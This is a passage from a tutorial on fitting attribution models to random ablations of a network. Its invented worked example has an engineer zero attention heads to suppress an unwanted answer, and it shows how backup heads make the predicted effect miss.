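The first fit describes the network under random ablations. Once the engineer has a candidate edit, measurements of ablations similar to that edit are more useful. If the edit involves eight components, the engineer can measure the network with each of their 256 subsets ablated. This shows exactly how the eight interact with one another, but not how they interact with the rest of the network.

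To cover more combinations of components, the engineer can refit on random sets of eight from a shortlist of 100. In 10,000 runs, each component appears about 800 times and each pair about 57 times, which is enough to detect large pair effects. The shortlist should include some lower-ranked components, since a backup component may have a low score.

The new fit will usually lead to a different edit, which also needs testing. If that edit's measured effect again falls far short of the prediction, the search is probably still finding errors in the attribution model. Repeating the cycle until an edit passes is also a form of selection, so the engineer should keep one set of inputs unused until the end and report the number of rounds.

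### A worked example

An engineer wants to stop a language model from giving one unwanted answer by zeroing at most four of its 100 attention heads. The numbers in this example are invented.

On the relevant prompts, the model favours the unwanted answer by a margin of 5.0. The plan requires the edit to lower this margin by at least 2.0, with an average absolute change of at most 0.2 on unrelated prompts. The measured effect must also be between half and twice the predicted effect.

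The engineer zeroes each head with probability 0.5 in 10,000 runs and fits a sum of scores. The held-out correlation is 0.95. The four highest-ranked heads each have a score of 0.8, so zeroing them should lower the margin by 3.2. On new prompts, the margin falls by only 0.8.

The engineer then goes through the possible causes:

- **Noise.** The part of the margin that the scores can't explain has a standard deviation of 0.6. With 10,000 runs, the standard error of each score is about 0.6/√(9,900 × 0.25), or 0.012. Selecting the largest errors can't account for a gap of 2.4.
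- **Different inputs.** On the prompts used for fitting, the edit also lowers the margin by 0.8.
- **The replacement value.** The fit and the edit both used zeros, and mean ablation gives a similar fall of 0.7.
- **The wrong scale.** Of 100 random sets of four heads, six lower the margin by more than 0.8. If the scores were only too large by a constant factor, the top four would still be the best choice, so the ranking must be wrong for small edits too.

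There is another clue. The attribution model predicts a margin of 6.2 for the *intact* network, where the real value is 5.0. It was accurate with about half of the heads missing, so the engineer zeroes the four chosen heads again while also zeroing various shares of the others:

| Other heads zeroed at random | Further fall from zeroing the four |
|---|---|
| half | 3.2 |
| a quarter | 2.0 |
| a tenth | 1.3 |
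| none | 0.8 |

The prediction of 3.2 is correct when half of the network's other heads are ablated. The effect is smaller when more of those heads remain, which suggests that some of them act as backups.

To find the backups, the engineer keeps the four chosen heads at zero and also zeroes each of the other 96 in turn. Zeroing each of four heads lowers the margin by a further 1.2, and zeroing any other head lowers it by at most 0.3. In the intact network, zeroing any one of these four backups has no effect. The engineer then zeroes each of the 16 pairs of a chosen head and a backup, and finds that each chosen head has its own backup. Zeroing a chosen head alone lowers the margin by 0.2, and zeroing it together with its backup lowers the margin by 1.4.

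The prediction was wrong because each backup was missing half of the time in the fitting data, while all four were working in the edited network. Each chosen head therefore received a score of 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8, but the real total effect was 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

The engineer now chooses two of the heads and their backups, and predicts that editing them will lower the margin by 2 × 1.4 = 2.8. The edit meets every limit in the plan. On the prompts kept for the final test, the margin falls by 2.7, and the average absolute change on unrelated prompts is 0.15. None of the 100 random sets of four lowers the margin by more than 1.2.

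With a budget of eight heads, the original scores would have predicted the fall correctly. The four backups were next in the ranking, with scores of 0.6 each, so the predicted fall for the top eight was 4 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 5.6. The real fall from zeroing all four heads and their backups is also 5.6 (4 × 1.4).
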